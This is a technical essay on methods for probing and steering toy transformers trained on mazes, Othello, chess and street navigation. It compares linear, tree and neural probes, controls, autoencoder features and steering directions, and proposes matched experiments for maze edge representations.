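Suppose there are 10,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, which cost 10,000 bits with no probe. Probe A predicts well after 100 examples, and from then on each label costs 0.1 bits. Probe B is useless until it has seen 2,000 examples, then matches A exactly. The totals are

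A: 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090 bits
B: 2,000 + 8,000 × 0.1 = 2,800 bits

Their final accuracy is the same, but A's shorter code length shows that the task was easier for A. Comparing code lengths would be useful for mazes, where a one-feature tree may need far fewer examples than a linear probe on 512 numbers, even if both reach 99% accuracy.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the reader into the definition of information. Their example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in an activation X about a label Y is

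I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

In the XOR code, for example, if the two bits are independent and each is 1 half of the time, together they contain one bit of information about the label. A tree of depth two can use all of this information, while a linear probe can use none.

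The definition of usable information resolves much of the disagreement between Pimentel and colleagues, who want the largest possible V, and Hewitt and Liang, who warn that a large V makes success hard to interpret. Both are right as long as researchers report which V they used. The definition also explains why probes often do better in later layers. Layers can't add mutual information with the input, but they can convert existing information into a form that a weak probe can use, much as decryption makes a message readable.

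A small neural network can do nearly everything a linear probe can and more, so if the network does much better, that is good evidence that the extra power matters. A decision tree of limited depth, however, is better than a linear probe at decoding some codes and worse at others. If the tree beats the probe, the reason may be its decision boundaries, or it may be that the tree was given better coordinates.

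### What matched comparisons have found

No one has published such a comparison for the four maze transformers, but *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compares linear and neural probes on the same data from a different maze solver. That solver, a hierarchical reasoning model, has about 27 million parameters and processes the same puzzle up to 16 times. It keeps two states, each with 512 numbers per grid cell, and updates the low-level state more often than the high-level one. The mazes were 30×30 grids, and the input marked each cell as wall or free.

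Linear probes could tell walls from free cells perfectly from the first step, as expected, since the input contains that information. Other targets concerned the model's own proposed path, such as whether it connected the start to the goal. On these, neural probes with two hidden layers did up to 17.4 points better than linear probes when reading the low-level state, with the biggest gains for whether the path connected start and goal. They did only modestly better when reading the high-level state. On sudoku, the average gain was below one point for either state.

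At first sight this is what a nonlinear maze code would look like. But there are several reasons to be careful.

Rodrigues and Kang give the linear probe an accuracy of 92.3% for connectivity in the final low-level state, so any gain over it can be at most 7.7 points. The gain of 17.4 therefore can't be a difference in raw accuracy from that figure. It may come from another scoring method or another set of fits.

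By the final step, about 93% of the model's paths were valid, and every valid path connects the start to the goal. A probe that always answered "connected" would therefore be right about 93% of the time, so the linear probe, with 92.3% accuracy, may have extracted nothing useful about connectivity from this state.

Poor fitting could also explain a probe's failure. The probes for these whole-maze facts had only 800 training mazes, of which perhaps 50 or 60 had an unconnected path. With 512 inputs, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 800 points, even a random one, so its training score does little to narrow down which weights will work on new mazes.

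The neural probe may also have computed connectivity itself, even if the model never did. A linear probe could decode whether a cell lies on the best path from the same state with 98.9% accuracy. Connectivity follows from the cells on the path, so a network with two hidden layers might compute it from this kind of information.

The study also found that a linear probe can score decently without finding a stable direction. For five of the nine local properties it examined in the high-level state, such as whether a cell is a dead end, linear probes were 78–85% accurate. But probes fitted with different random seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.19, compared with about 0.035 for random directions. This may explain why removing probe directions from the model's state changed its answers about as little as removing random ones.

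The benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues is much larger and better controlled, but it doesn't include decision trees on autoencoder features.

Their results do show that an unmatched comparison can easily mislead. In one test, probes on autoencoder features beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations could combine tokens too. More than half of the apparent success had come from reading more positions. The two maze papers also use different token positions, so the same mistake would be easy to make when comparing them.

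Features can also be narrower than they seem. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. A maze feature that works on 5×5 grids might also perform worse on a different kind of maze. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating their work on toy models, such as those trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. Maze transformers would suit this well.

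### The missing maze experiment

The experiment would probe each trained transformer at two positions, the semicolon that closes an edge and the path-start position. At each position, it would test three kinds of probe (linear, decision tree and a neural network with one small hidden layer) on two kinds of input (the raw vector and the autoencoder features). That makes 12 combinations, or 480 probes per layer for the 40 edges of a 5×5 grid, all of which take little compute to train. It would be sensible to train a separate autoencoder for the path-start position, because each maze has only one such position and 24 semicolons, so a shared autoencoder might represent it poorly.

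The label has to differ slightly between the two positions. At a semicolon, it marks whether the edge just listed is, for example, (1,1) ↔ (0,1), while at the path-start position it marks whether the maze contains that edge. Probes can therefore be compared fairly within each position but not across them. At semicolons, at least half of the negative examples should share a cell with the target edge, because otherwise a feature for one cell could be mistaken for a feature for the edge.

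Every probe should see the same training and test mazes, with all the semicolons from one maze on the same side of the split. Any threshold a probe uses should be trainable, and every probe should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each method ten attempts. Training on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples would show whether a gap closes with more data, and would also provide the blocks for Voita and Titov's online code.

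**Shuffled labels.** Shuffling the true labels among the mazes should bring every probe down to the level of a constant guess on new mazes. If one stays above it, information is leaking from the training set to the test set. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats its shuffling ten times and averages the results. It also uses a score that suits mazes, where different edges have different base rates:

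error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

A constant guess gets 58% of a 6×6 maze's inner walls and openings right. If the control also gets 58%, a probe that gets 76% makes about 42% fewer errors than the control, and one that gets 88% makes about 71% fewer.

**Random labels for list positions.** Stan's vectors also contain the position in the list, which a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar problem in language models. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Both would apply directly to semicolons.

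For the path-start position, a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would use a fact that the maze determines but the network has no reason to store, such as whether at least one of two randomly chosen pairs of edges has both edges open. If a tree or neural probe reads such facts as easily as it reads real edges, its success with real edges is weak evidence that the network stores them.

**An untrained model** with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture alone. This can be a lot. Hewitt and Liang's probes tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. In an untrained maze transformer, attention would probably be spread over many tokens, so the path-start vector would hold something like the number of openings at each cell, and linear probes would beat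 a constant guess.

**Input-only baselines.** These probes never see the network. At a semicolon, the baseline would get the two cells just listed, which is already enough for a perfect score. Decoding an edge there shows that the network has copied two cells and perhaps joined them, and nothing more. At the path-start position, one baseline would get the number of openings at each cell and another would get the other 39 edges. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information that fits this comparison. With W for the baseline's input and Z for the activation, it is

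H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z)

or the number of bits that the activation saves a probe that already has the baseline's input. For complete mazes and a baseline with the other 39 edges, it is zero however well the network stores the last edge, because a linear probe can count.

Edited mazes can show whether a probe reads an edge directly or infers it from other edges. Ordinary held-out mazes can't, because they obey the same rules as the training mazes. The test for the loop rule opens the fourth side of a square whose other three sides are open, and closes an edge elsewhere so that the list keeps its length. A probe that reads the fourth side will predict "open", while one that infers it from the other three will predict "wall". Deleting a distant edge tests for counting, because a probe that computes 24 minus the number of other open edges will then classify every wall as open. The networks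 never saw loops in training, so the test should include a check that probes for unrelated edges still work on the edited mazes.

Here are roughly the results we would expect under each explanation for a given edge at a given position. The decision tree takes autoencoder features as input, and the other two probes take the raw vector.

| Explanation | Linear probe | Tree | Neural probe | What would single it out |
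|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear code | low, even with plenty of data | high if the features match the code | high | the answers survive the edits, and no simpler label turns up |
| Wrong variable | low | medium to high | high | a linear probe for another label is nearly perfect |
| Wrong position | low | low | low | a linear probe succeeds at another position |
| Poor fit | low at first | often higher | varies | the linear score rises with more data or a new threshold, or its AUC is already high |
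| A tree that computes | low to medium | high | high | the answers fail on edited mazes, and made-up facts are as easy as edges |
| True absence | baseline | baseline | baseline | no gain over the untrained model or the input-only baselines, at any sample size |

A nonlinear code and a wrong variable give the same probe results until someone thinks of the right label. Between 2022 and 2023, the diagnosis for the Othello network changed from nonlinear code to wrong variable, although the network itself had not changed. "Nonlinear code" is therefore always a provisional diagnosis, which becomes more credible each time a reasonable alternative label fails.

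A tree can also do badly because of the autoencoder rather than the network. If the autoencoder has dropped the edge or spread it over many features, the tree will fail even though the linear probe on the raw vector succeeds. The experiment therefore also needs linear probes on the autoencoder features. If they fail along with the tree while the probe on the raw vector succeeds, the autoencoder is probably the cause.

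The semicolons are the place to start probing in both Stan and hallway. If linear probes succeed there in hallway, the network represents the edges, but they don't reach the path-start position in a readable form.

### What a null result can support

Even if every probe at hallway's path-start position scored at the baseline, the edges could still be encoded in that vector in a form those probes can't decode. The binary fraction at the start of this section contains a complete maze, but a linear probe, a shallow tree and a small neural network would all fail on most of its digits. No finite set of probes can rule out every possible code, so any report of this result has to name the kinds of probe that failed.

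A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of training examples. If the two normally distributed clouds in the earlier 512-dimensional example had centres only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best possible linear probe would be right 54.0% of the time. The simple probe built from class averages would be right about 50.6% of the time after 1,000 balanced examples and 51.6% after 10,000. It would need roughly 170,000 to get within half a percentage point of the best. On 10,000 balanced test examples, guessing scores between 49% and 51% in about 95 experiments out of 100, so the result from the probe with 1,000 training examples would look like guessing. Although the signal exists, it would probably be of little use to the network either.

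A null result should therefore include an upper limit on how much the probes improved on the baseline. A defensible claim might be that "linear probes, depth-limited trees and small neural networks, trained on 10,000 mazes to predict this edge from the path-start vector after layer 3, beat the baseline by at most one point." Training the same probes on a label that the network certainly represents at that position would strengthen the claim by showing that the probes can work there.

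The probed position matters most, because the edge list stays in the maze transformer's context and every layer can attend to the positions that hold the cells. An edge can be missing from the path-start vector while the network can still look it up, as hallway may do.

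## What steering adds to a probe

An accurate probe shows only a correlation, because a network may carry information it never uses. For example, the first layer of a maze transformer could copy each edge's two cells to its semicolon, while all later layers ignore the semicolons and read the cells from their original positions. A probe at the semicolons would find every edge, but erasing the semicolon vectors would not change the model's path.

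Steering tests whether the network uses the information. A researcher changes an activation during a run, leaves the weights and the input alone, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the 3×3 maze drawn earlier, the path from (0,0) to (2,1) takes five steps, by way of (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (2,0).

Opening (0,0) ↔ (1,0) would shorten the path to three steps, through (1,0) and (2,0). Suppose someone edits the semicolon vectors to represent this edge, and the model then writes the three-step path. The edge isn't in the text, so the model must have got it from the edited vectors.

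For this inference to hold, the edit must change the representation of this edge and little else. The prediction must also be specific enough that a model merely damaged by the edit would not match it by luck.

### Switching edges on and off

Spies and colleagues ran this kind of test on Stan and Terry. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, in which they had changed one edge's feature. They set the feature to its highest value in a small dataset to add the edge, or to zero to remove it. They tried 200 examples per feature and scored only those that the model had solved before the edit. They called an edit successful if the model then acted as if the maze had changed. In one example, switching on Terry's feature for (1,2) ↔ (1,3) changed the model's path, while the unmodified reconstruction did not.

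They made each edit at every semicolon, because an edge that isn't in the maze has no semicolon of its own. This made little difference for removals, since an edge's feature is almost always zero at the other semicolons.

Adding edges worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and every removal failed. But Stan's failed removals are not evidence about its features. In a maze without loops, closing an edge on the path leaves no route to the target, so a removal test has to start from a maze with an extra edge. In a complete 5×5 maze, one extra edge moves the path-start marker from position 104 to 108. Stan uses learned positions and already failed on inputs with more edges than those in its training data.

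The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from Terry alone. Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer relies more on signs that an edge is present than on their absence. The experiment may also have favoured additions, because an addition writes the edge at full strength at every semicolon, while a removal in effect changes only one. After a removal, the edge's two cells are also still in the text, where later layers can read them again. Nothing in the text contradicts an added edge, because the text never lists walls. Adding an edge at a single semicolon would test whether the number of semicolons matters, and blocking later attention to the removed edge's cells would test whether rereading them matters.

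Stan's 35% success rate shows that it could sometimes use an extra edge added as a feature, even though it failed when the text contained one. Spies and colleagues conclude that its maze-solving can partly generalise once the position encodings are bypassed. That seems reasonable, but they report no success rate for random or unrelated features to compare with the 35%. They also don't say whether the added edge changed the correct path in every example. In the 3×3 maze, opening either of two walls shortens the path, opening (2,1) ↔ (2,2) creates a second route of equal length, and opening (1,1) ↔ (1,2) makes no difference. If cases like the last one counted, an edit with no effect would have scored as a success.

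The edits mostly worked less well when the team set every added feature to a fixed value of 10, possibly because features differ in scale. For the edge (4,4) ↔ (4,5), the strongest activation the team shows is about 4.7 in Terry and 12 in Stan, so a value of 10 is more than twice Terry's observed maximum but slightly below Stan's.

### Why had linear directions failed to steer?

Spies and colleagues also suggest why steering maze models with linear probes had failed before. They argue that in Stan, pushing the activations along a probe's direction to add one edge would also change feature 1422, which all edges share, and so disturb a general semicolon signal.

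The paper does not test this explanation, although it makes predictions that would be easy to check. In Stan, removing the component along feature 1422 from a probe's direction should make that direction steer better. In Terry, which has no shared feature, a probe's direction should steer about as well as the autoencoder's.

One of their own results complicates the explanation. For an edge, the output of Stan's attention heads best matches the specific feature minus 0.6 times the shared one, so the network itself seems to lower the shared feature when it writes an edge. The damage would then have to come from changing that feature by the wrong amount, rather than from changing it at all. Adding the specific feature while subtracting 0.6 times the shared one might do better than 35%, but nobody has reported that edit.

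The position of the edit could also explain the earlier failure. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' probes read a single vector at the path-start position. Even if that vector were edited, later layers might still look up the true edges in the list, in which case no direction would have worked there, including one from an autoencoder. The successful edits used different models and a different position, and changed many vectors at once, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the autoencoder.

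### Reading directions and writing directions

There is a more general reason why a good probe can give a poor steering direction. Suppose two activations are

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

where s is the signal, such as whether an edge is present, and n is something else that varies, such as a position signal. The probe with weights (1, −1) reads s perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second activation contains no information about s, and its weight only serves to cancel n.

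For the vector (3, 3), where s = 0 and n = 3, we can try to switch the edge on by raising s to 1.

| Edit | New vector | New s | New n |
|---|---|---|---|
| add (1, −1) | (4, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| add (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 2.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| add (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 | 3 |

The probe's weights, (1, −1), are the right direction for reading the signal, but adding them always changes n as well, even at the right strength. If later layers use n, they receive a false position along with the new edge. Adding (1, 0) changes only s, so it is the right direction for steering.

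Neuroscientists know this problem from decoding brain activity. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses nearly the same example for two brain connections, one of which contains only noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise. Both correct for this with a method from Haufe and colleagues (2014), which turns a decoder's weights w into a pattern a:

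a = Σw / var(s)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a probe that outputs s exactly, each entry of Σw is the covariance between one activation and s. If s and n are independent, this covariance is var(s) for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0).

For a yes-or-no fact y and a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern is even simpler to find. Such a probe satisfies

Σw = cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

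where p is the share of "yes" examples, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for "yes" and "no". The pattern therefore points from one class average to the other, and a researcher can calculate it without training a probe at all.

A street-navigation model shows how much the choice of direction can matter. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied TaxiGPT, a 48-layer transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. They compared two directions for each intersection: the weights of a linear probe, and the average vector at that intersection minus the overall average. Both were good for reading the taxi's current intersection, with accuracy of up to 99.7% for the averages and 98.1% for the probe.

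For steering, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same goal but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted the first intersection's direction, added the second's, and checked whether the model chose the move that would reach the goal from the second. The average-based directions succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 0% with no edit and 8.0% with the directions of random intersections. The probe's weights succeeded in at most 59.0% across the layers tested.

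Some of this gap may come from the strength of the steering rather than its direction. Beckmann and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strengths for the average-based directions, and success ranged from 49% to 93%. They instead scaled the probe's weights to the size of the residual stream, and they report no similar set of combinations for those weights.

Spies and colleagues' explanation is a special case of the same problem, where n is Stan's shared feature. If they are right, the solution may be a better writing direction rather than an autoencoder, and the difference between two averages might have been enough. But if n tends to be higher when the edge is present, that difference will include some of n. Mazes with and without an edge also differ in their correct paths, for example, which spoiled the team's first attempt to find edge features by comparison.

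### Steering an Othello network

A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so Li and colleagues used its gradient to steer their Othello network. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation to lower the probe's loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the cross-entropy between the probe's current prediction and the target board, and α is the step size. To turn a white piece on E6 black, they moved the vector step by step in the direction that raised the probe's predicted probability of a black piece there.

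One such edit was not enough. In an example they show, the next layer restored the original piece because it could still draw on the unedited vectors from earlier moves. They therefore edited the last position at layer 4, ran one layer, edited again, and continued to the final layer. After the later edits, the network stopped restoring the piece. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write to and read from. Controlling a representation may take edits at several layers, even if one layer is enough to read it. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) takes the same approach to a 2×2 Rubik's cube, using linear probes to overwrite the cube's state in blocks 5 to 7 of an eight-block transformer. The edit succeeds if the model's top move suits the new state and not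 the old one.

Li and colleagues tested 2,000 edits, each changing one square. If the changed board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal ones missing from it. The edits reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 for boards that can arise in legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that cannot.

This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, but it isn't evidence that the code is nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues later controlled the same network with simple vector arithmetic, after relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours". Zhang and colleagues report that a linear representation of the opponent's pieces steers the network's decisions. Once the turn is fixed, changing a piece's colour is the same as changing its owner, so the nonlinear probe's gradient may have pointed along the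 linear direction for the owner.

### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 when an edge is open and 0 when it is closed, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but a value above 0.3 would make a later layer change the path. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which separates open edges from closed ones. The researcher takes the vector (0, 0) from a maze where the edge is closed and replaces its component along (1, 1) with that of (1, 0), the vector from a maze where the edge is open. The result is (0.5, 0.5), and the path changes as predicted, but only because the second coordinate is now above 0.3.

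Both of the original vectors were normal, but the edited one has a value in its second coordinate that no maze produces. The network still doesn't use the first coordinate, where the information is. Editing the two coordinates separately would show this, because only the second has any effect, and it never carries information in normal runs. It is harder to know how to split a direction in 512 dimensions, but a researcher can still check whether the edited activations stay within the normal range.

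The edge additions in Stan and Terry go outside that range. They put the same edge at every semicolon, which no real maze does, and each semicolon would then contain two edges. But to count as a success, the model had to write a path that fitted the changed maze, and random disruption would seldom produce one. Removals are closer to normal because a feature's usual value is zero, so any successful removals in Terry are cleaner evidence than the additions.

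A successful edit may also work for a reason unrelated to the concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines absolute pins, where a piece can't move because moving would expose its own king, in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. A linear probe detected pins well above several baselines, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the model's value predictions. But a placebo direction nearly at right angles to the pin direction had a larger effect at the same strength. It represented a broader concept, a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen.

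Random directions alone would be too easy a control for this. In a different chess model, a random edit of the same length as the real one left the top move unchanged 98.75% of the time. Beating such a control shows that a direction affects the model, but the effect may come from a related concept. The result also depends on which output is measured. The pin edit often shifted the value prediction but rarely changed the recommended move.

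Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, with flexible enough nonlinear maps, almost any causal story about a network can be made to fit. As an extreme example, suppose someone builds a lookup table that matches every activation vector to the maze that produced it. To flip an edge, they look up the maze, flip the edge in it, and insert the vector for the new maze. The model will write the right path for the new maze, because it now has exactly the vector that maze would have produced. The experiment succeeds whatever code the network uses, so we can't learn anything about the code from it.

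Tests on boards that no legal game can produce give the Othello result some support, because a lookup table would have no vectors to copy for those boards. The later success with vector arithmetic gives stronger support, because adding a fixed direction is much less likely to produce the result by itself. For the same reason, simple edits are preferable for mazes, with one direction per edge, fixed in advance and tested on new mazes.

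### When a failed edit misleads

If an edit fails, the network may still use the information. The network may restore the original value from another position, as the Othello network did, or the edit may have the wrong strength or direction. The edit may also be in the wrong layer, and the layer where a probe reads best is a poor guide to where steering works best. In TaxiGPT, probes read best at layer 18, but steering worked best at layer 11. The best layers for probing and steering also differed in the pin study.

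Some facts really are idle, however, at least on a given route. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 is about 15.9, so the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of new cases correctly.

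Linear probes at the token for D explained 96% of the variance in the quotient N / Bᴰ. To test whether the model calculates the quotient there and sends it to the positions that write the answer, Darade and Thorat changed what those positions could read from that token through attention. They replaced the token's keys and values with those from a donor problem that differed only in N, only in B or only in D.

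The route carries the digit position, and the quotient plays no visible part in it. When the donor differed only in D, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. When it differed only in N or only in B, they kept their original answer in every case. If the answer positions read the quotient, a donor with a different N should change the answer. For example, replacing 255 with 100 would make the quotient 6.25, which should move the answer towards 6.

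The finding covers one route. A separate search found a set of about 20% of the attention connections that still got 93.4% of answers right. In that set, N, B and D travelled mostly separately and came together only at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat don't claim that this circuit is unique, and they don't fully explain what happens at the answer positions, so the network could still use a quotient there. The probes could also decode much of the quotient from untrained networks, so its high score at the token for D may owe little to what the network learned.

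Blocking attention can put a network in a state it never normally enters. The donor method avoids this problem, and it would suit mazes well because two mazes can differ by a single edge.

### Do autoencoder features steer better?

Linear probes did much better in one direct comparison, reported in the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games, then tried to delete the piece it was about to move by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. They measured how much probability the model then gave to moves that were legal without the piece.

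Edits using linear probes reached 88%, and edits using probes based on sparse autoencoders reached 41%. The score with no edit was also 41.0%, because the model already gave some probability to other pieces' moves, so the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. In a normal run, the model gave 99.7% of its probability to legal moves, so the linear edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 41.0% and 99.7%.

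This result also shows that the direction a probe uses to read a feature can be good enough for editing it. The probe's weights will be similar to the ideal editing direction when noise isn't strongly shared across many activations. Even so, reading accuracy did not predict how well steering worked at each layer. Probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best from layer 3 to layer 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that edits outside this range work less well because the network has either not yet encoded the board or already used it.

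The comparison contradicts the maze result less directly than the numbers make it seem. Spies and colleagues switched individual features on and off. Davis and colleagues built one direction per piece from all the autoencoder's features, either by training a probe on them or by comparing their averages, and translated it back into the residual stream. Davis and colleagues' autoencoders also reconstructed the stream less faithfully. Replacing the stream with the reconstruction raised the chess model's loss by 0.25 on average, but left the maze models' error unchanged to two decimals.

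The chess autoencoders also had to represent more at once. They averaged only about 14 active features, but a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so most opening positions have too many pieces for each to have its own active feature. A semicolon in a maze has to represent only one edge. The path-start position is more like the chessboard, since a complete 5×5 maze has 24 edges and Terry's autoencoder averages about 21 active features. An autoencoder trained on that position might steer as badly as the chess ones did.

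### A steering test for maze edges

A better maze experiment would swap edges instead of adding or removing them. Closing (1,1) ↔ (1,0) in the 3×3 maze splits it into two parts, and three other edges could rejoin them. Each gives a complete maze with no loops, the same number of edges and a different path from (0,0) to (2,1):

| Edge in place of (1,1) ↔ (1,0) | Predicted path |
|---|---|
| none, the original maze | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) |
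| (0,0) ↔ (1,0) | (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) |
| (1,1) ↔ (2,1) | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (2,1) |
| (2,1) ↔ (2,2) | (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) |

The input keeps its original length, so the experimenter could run the test even on Stan. The experimenter would first check that the model solves all four mazes when given them as text. Then, only at the semicolon after (1,1) ↔ (1,0), the experimenter would switch off that edge's feature and switch on the replacement edge's feature.

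Before trying any direction, it would be worth copying the whole vector at that semicolon from a run on the swapped maze, which gives a rough upper limit on the effect of steering there. If even the full copy doesn't change the path, later layers must be getting the edge from somewhere else, most likely the two cell tokens, which still specify the old edge. In that case, a direction's failure at that semicolon wouldn't be evidence against it, and the experimenter would need to change or block the cell tokens as well.

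If the full copy works, the same mazes can be used to compare three directions: the autoencoder's features, the linear probe's weights, and the difference between average vectors with and without the edge. In Stan, testing the explanation for the earlier failures requires two more: the probe's direction without its component along feature 1422, and the specific feature minus 0.6 times the shared one. If the average-based direction steers and the probe's weights don't, the problem was the choice of direction, and fixing it doesn't require an autoencoder.

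Two controls, the unmodified reconstruction and a random direction of the same length, should leave the path unchanged. The other two replacement edges are a harder test because they are real edges close to the target, and two of the three replacement edges share a cell with the edge they replace. Each edit should produce its own path and neither of the others. A direction that represents only "something near (1,1)" would fail this test even if it easily outperformed random directions.

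The natural unit for the strength of a steering edit is the feature's average value when its edge is present. Testing 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that value would show whether success depends on an unnaturally strong edit. Switching an edge off needs its own scale. In the TaxiGPT grid, subtracting too much of the old intersection could undo the benefit of adding the new one. The experimenter should choose the strengths on one set of mazes and report results on another.

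**Side effects.** The path from (0,2) to (2,2) runs through (1,2) in all four mazes, so the edit should not change it. Any change to that path counts as damage, as do steps through walls on the main path. Probes for the other edges at later layers can show whether the edit altered more of the map than intended.

Scoring only complete paths could hide a partial effect. In *One Model, Two Roles* (2026), restricting a recurrent maze solver's attention in different ways always brought exact solutions close to zero, and only the accuracy on single cells could distinguish the restrictions. For the swapped mazes, the finer score uses the model's next step at the cell where the old and new paths diverge, which is (0,0) for the first replacement, (1,1) for the second and (0,1) for the third. With 200 mazes per edit, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 7 percentage points either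 way, and 1,000 mazes would reduce it to about 3.
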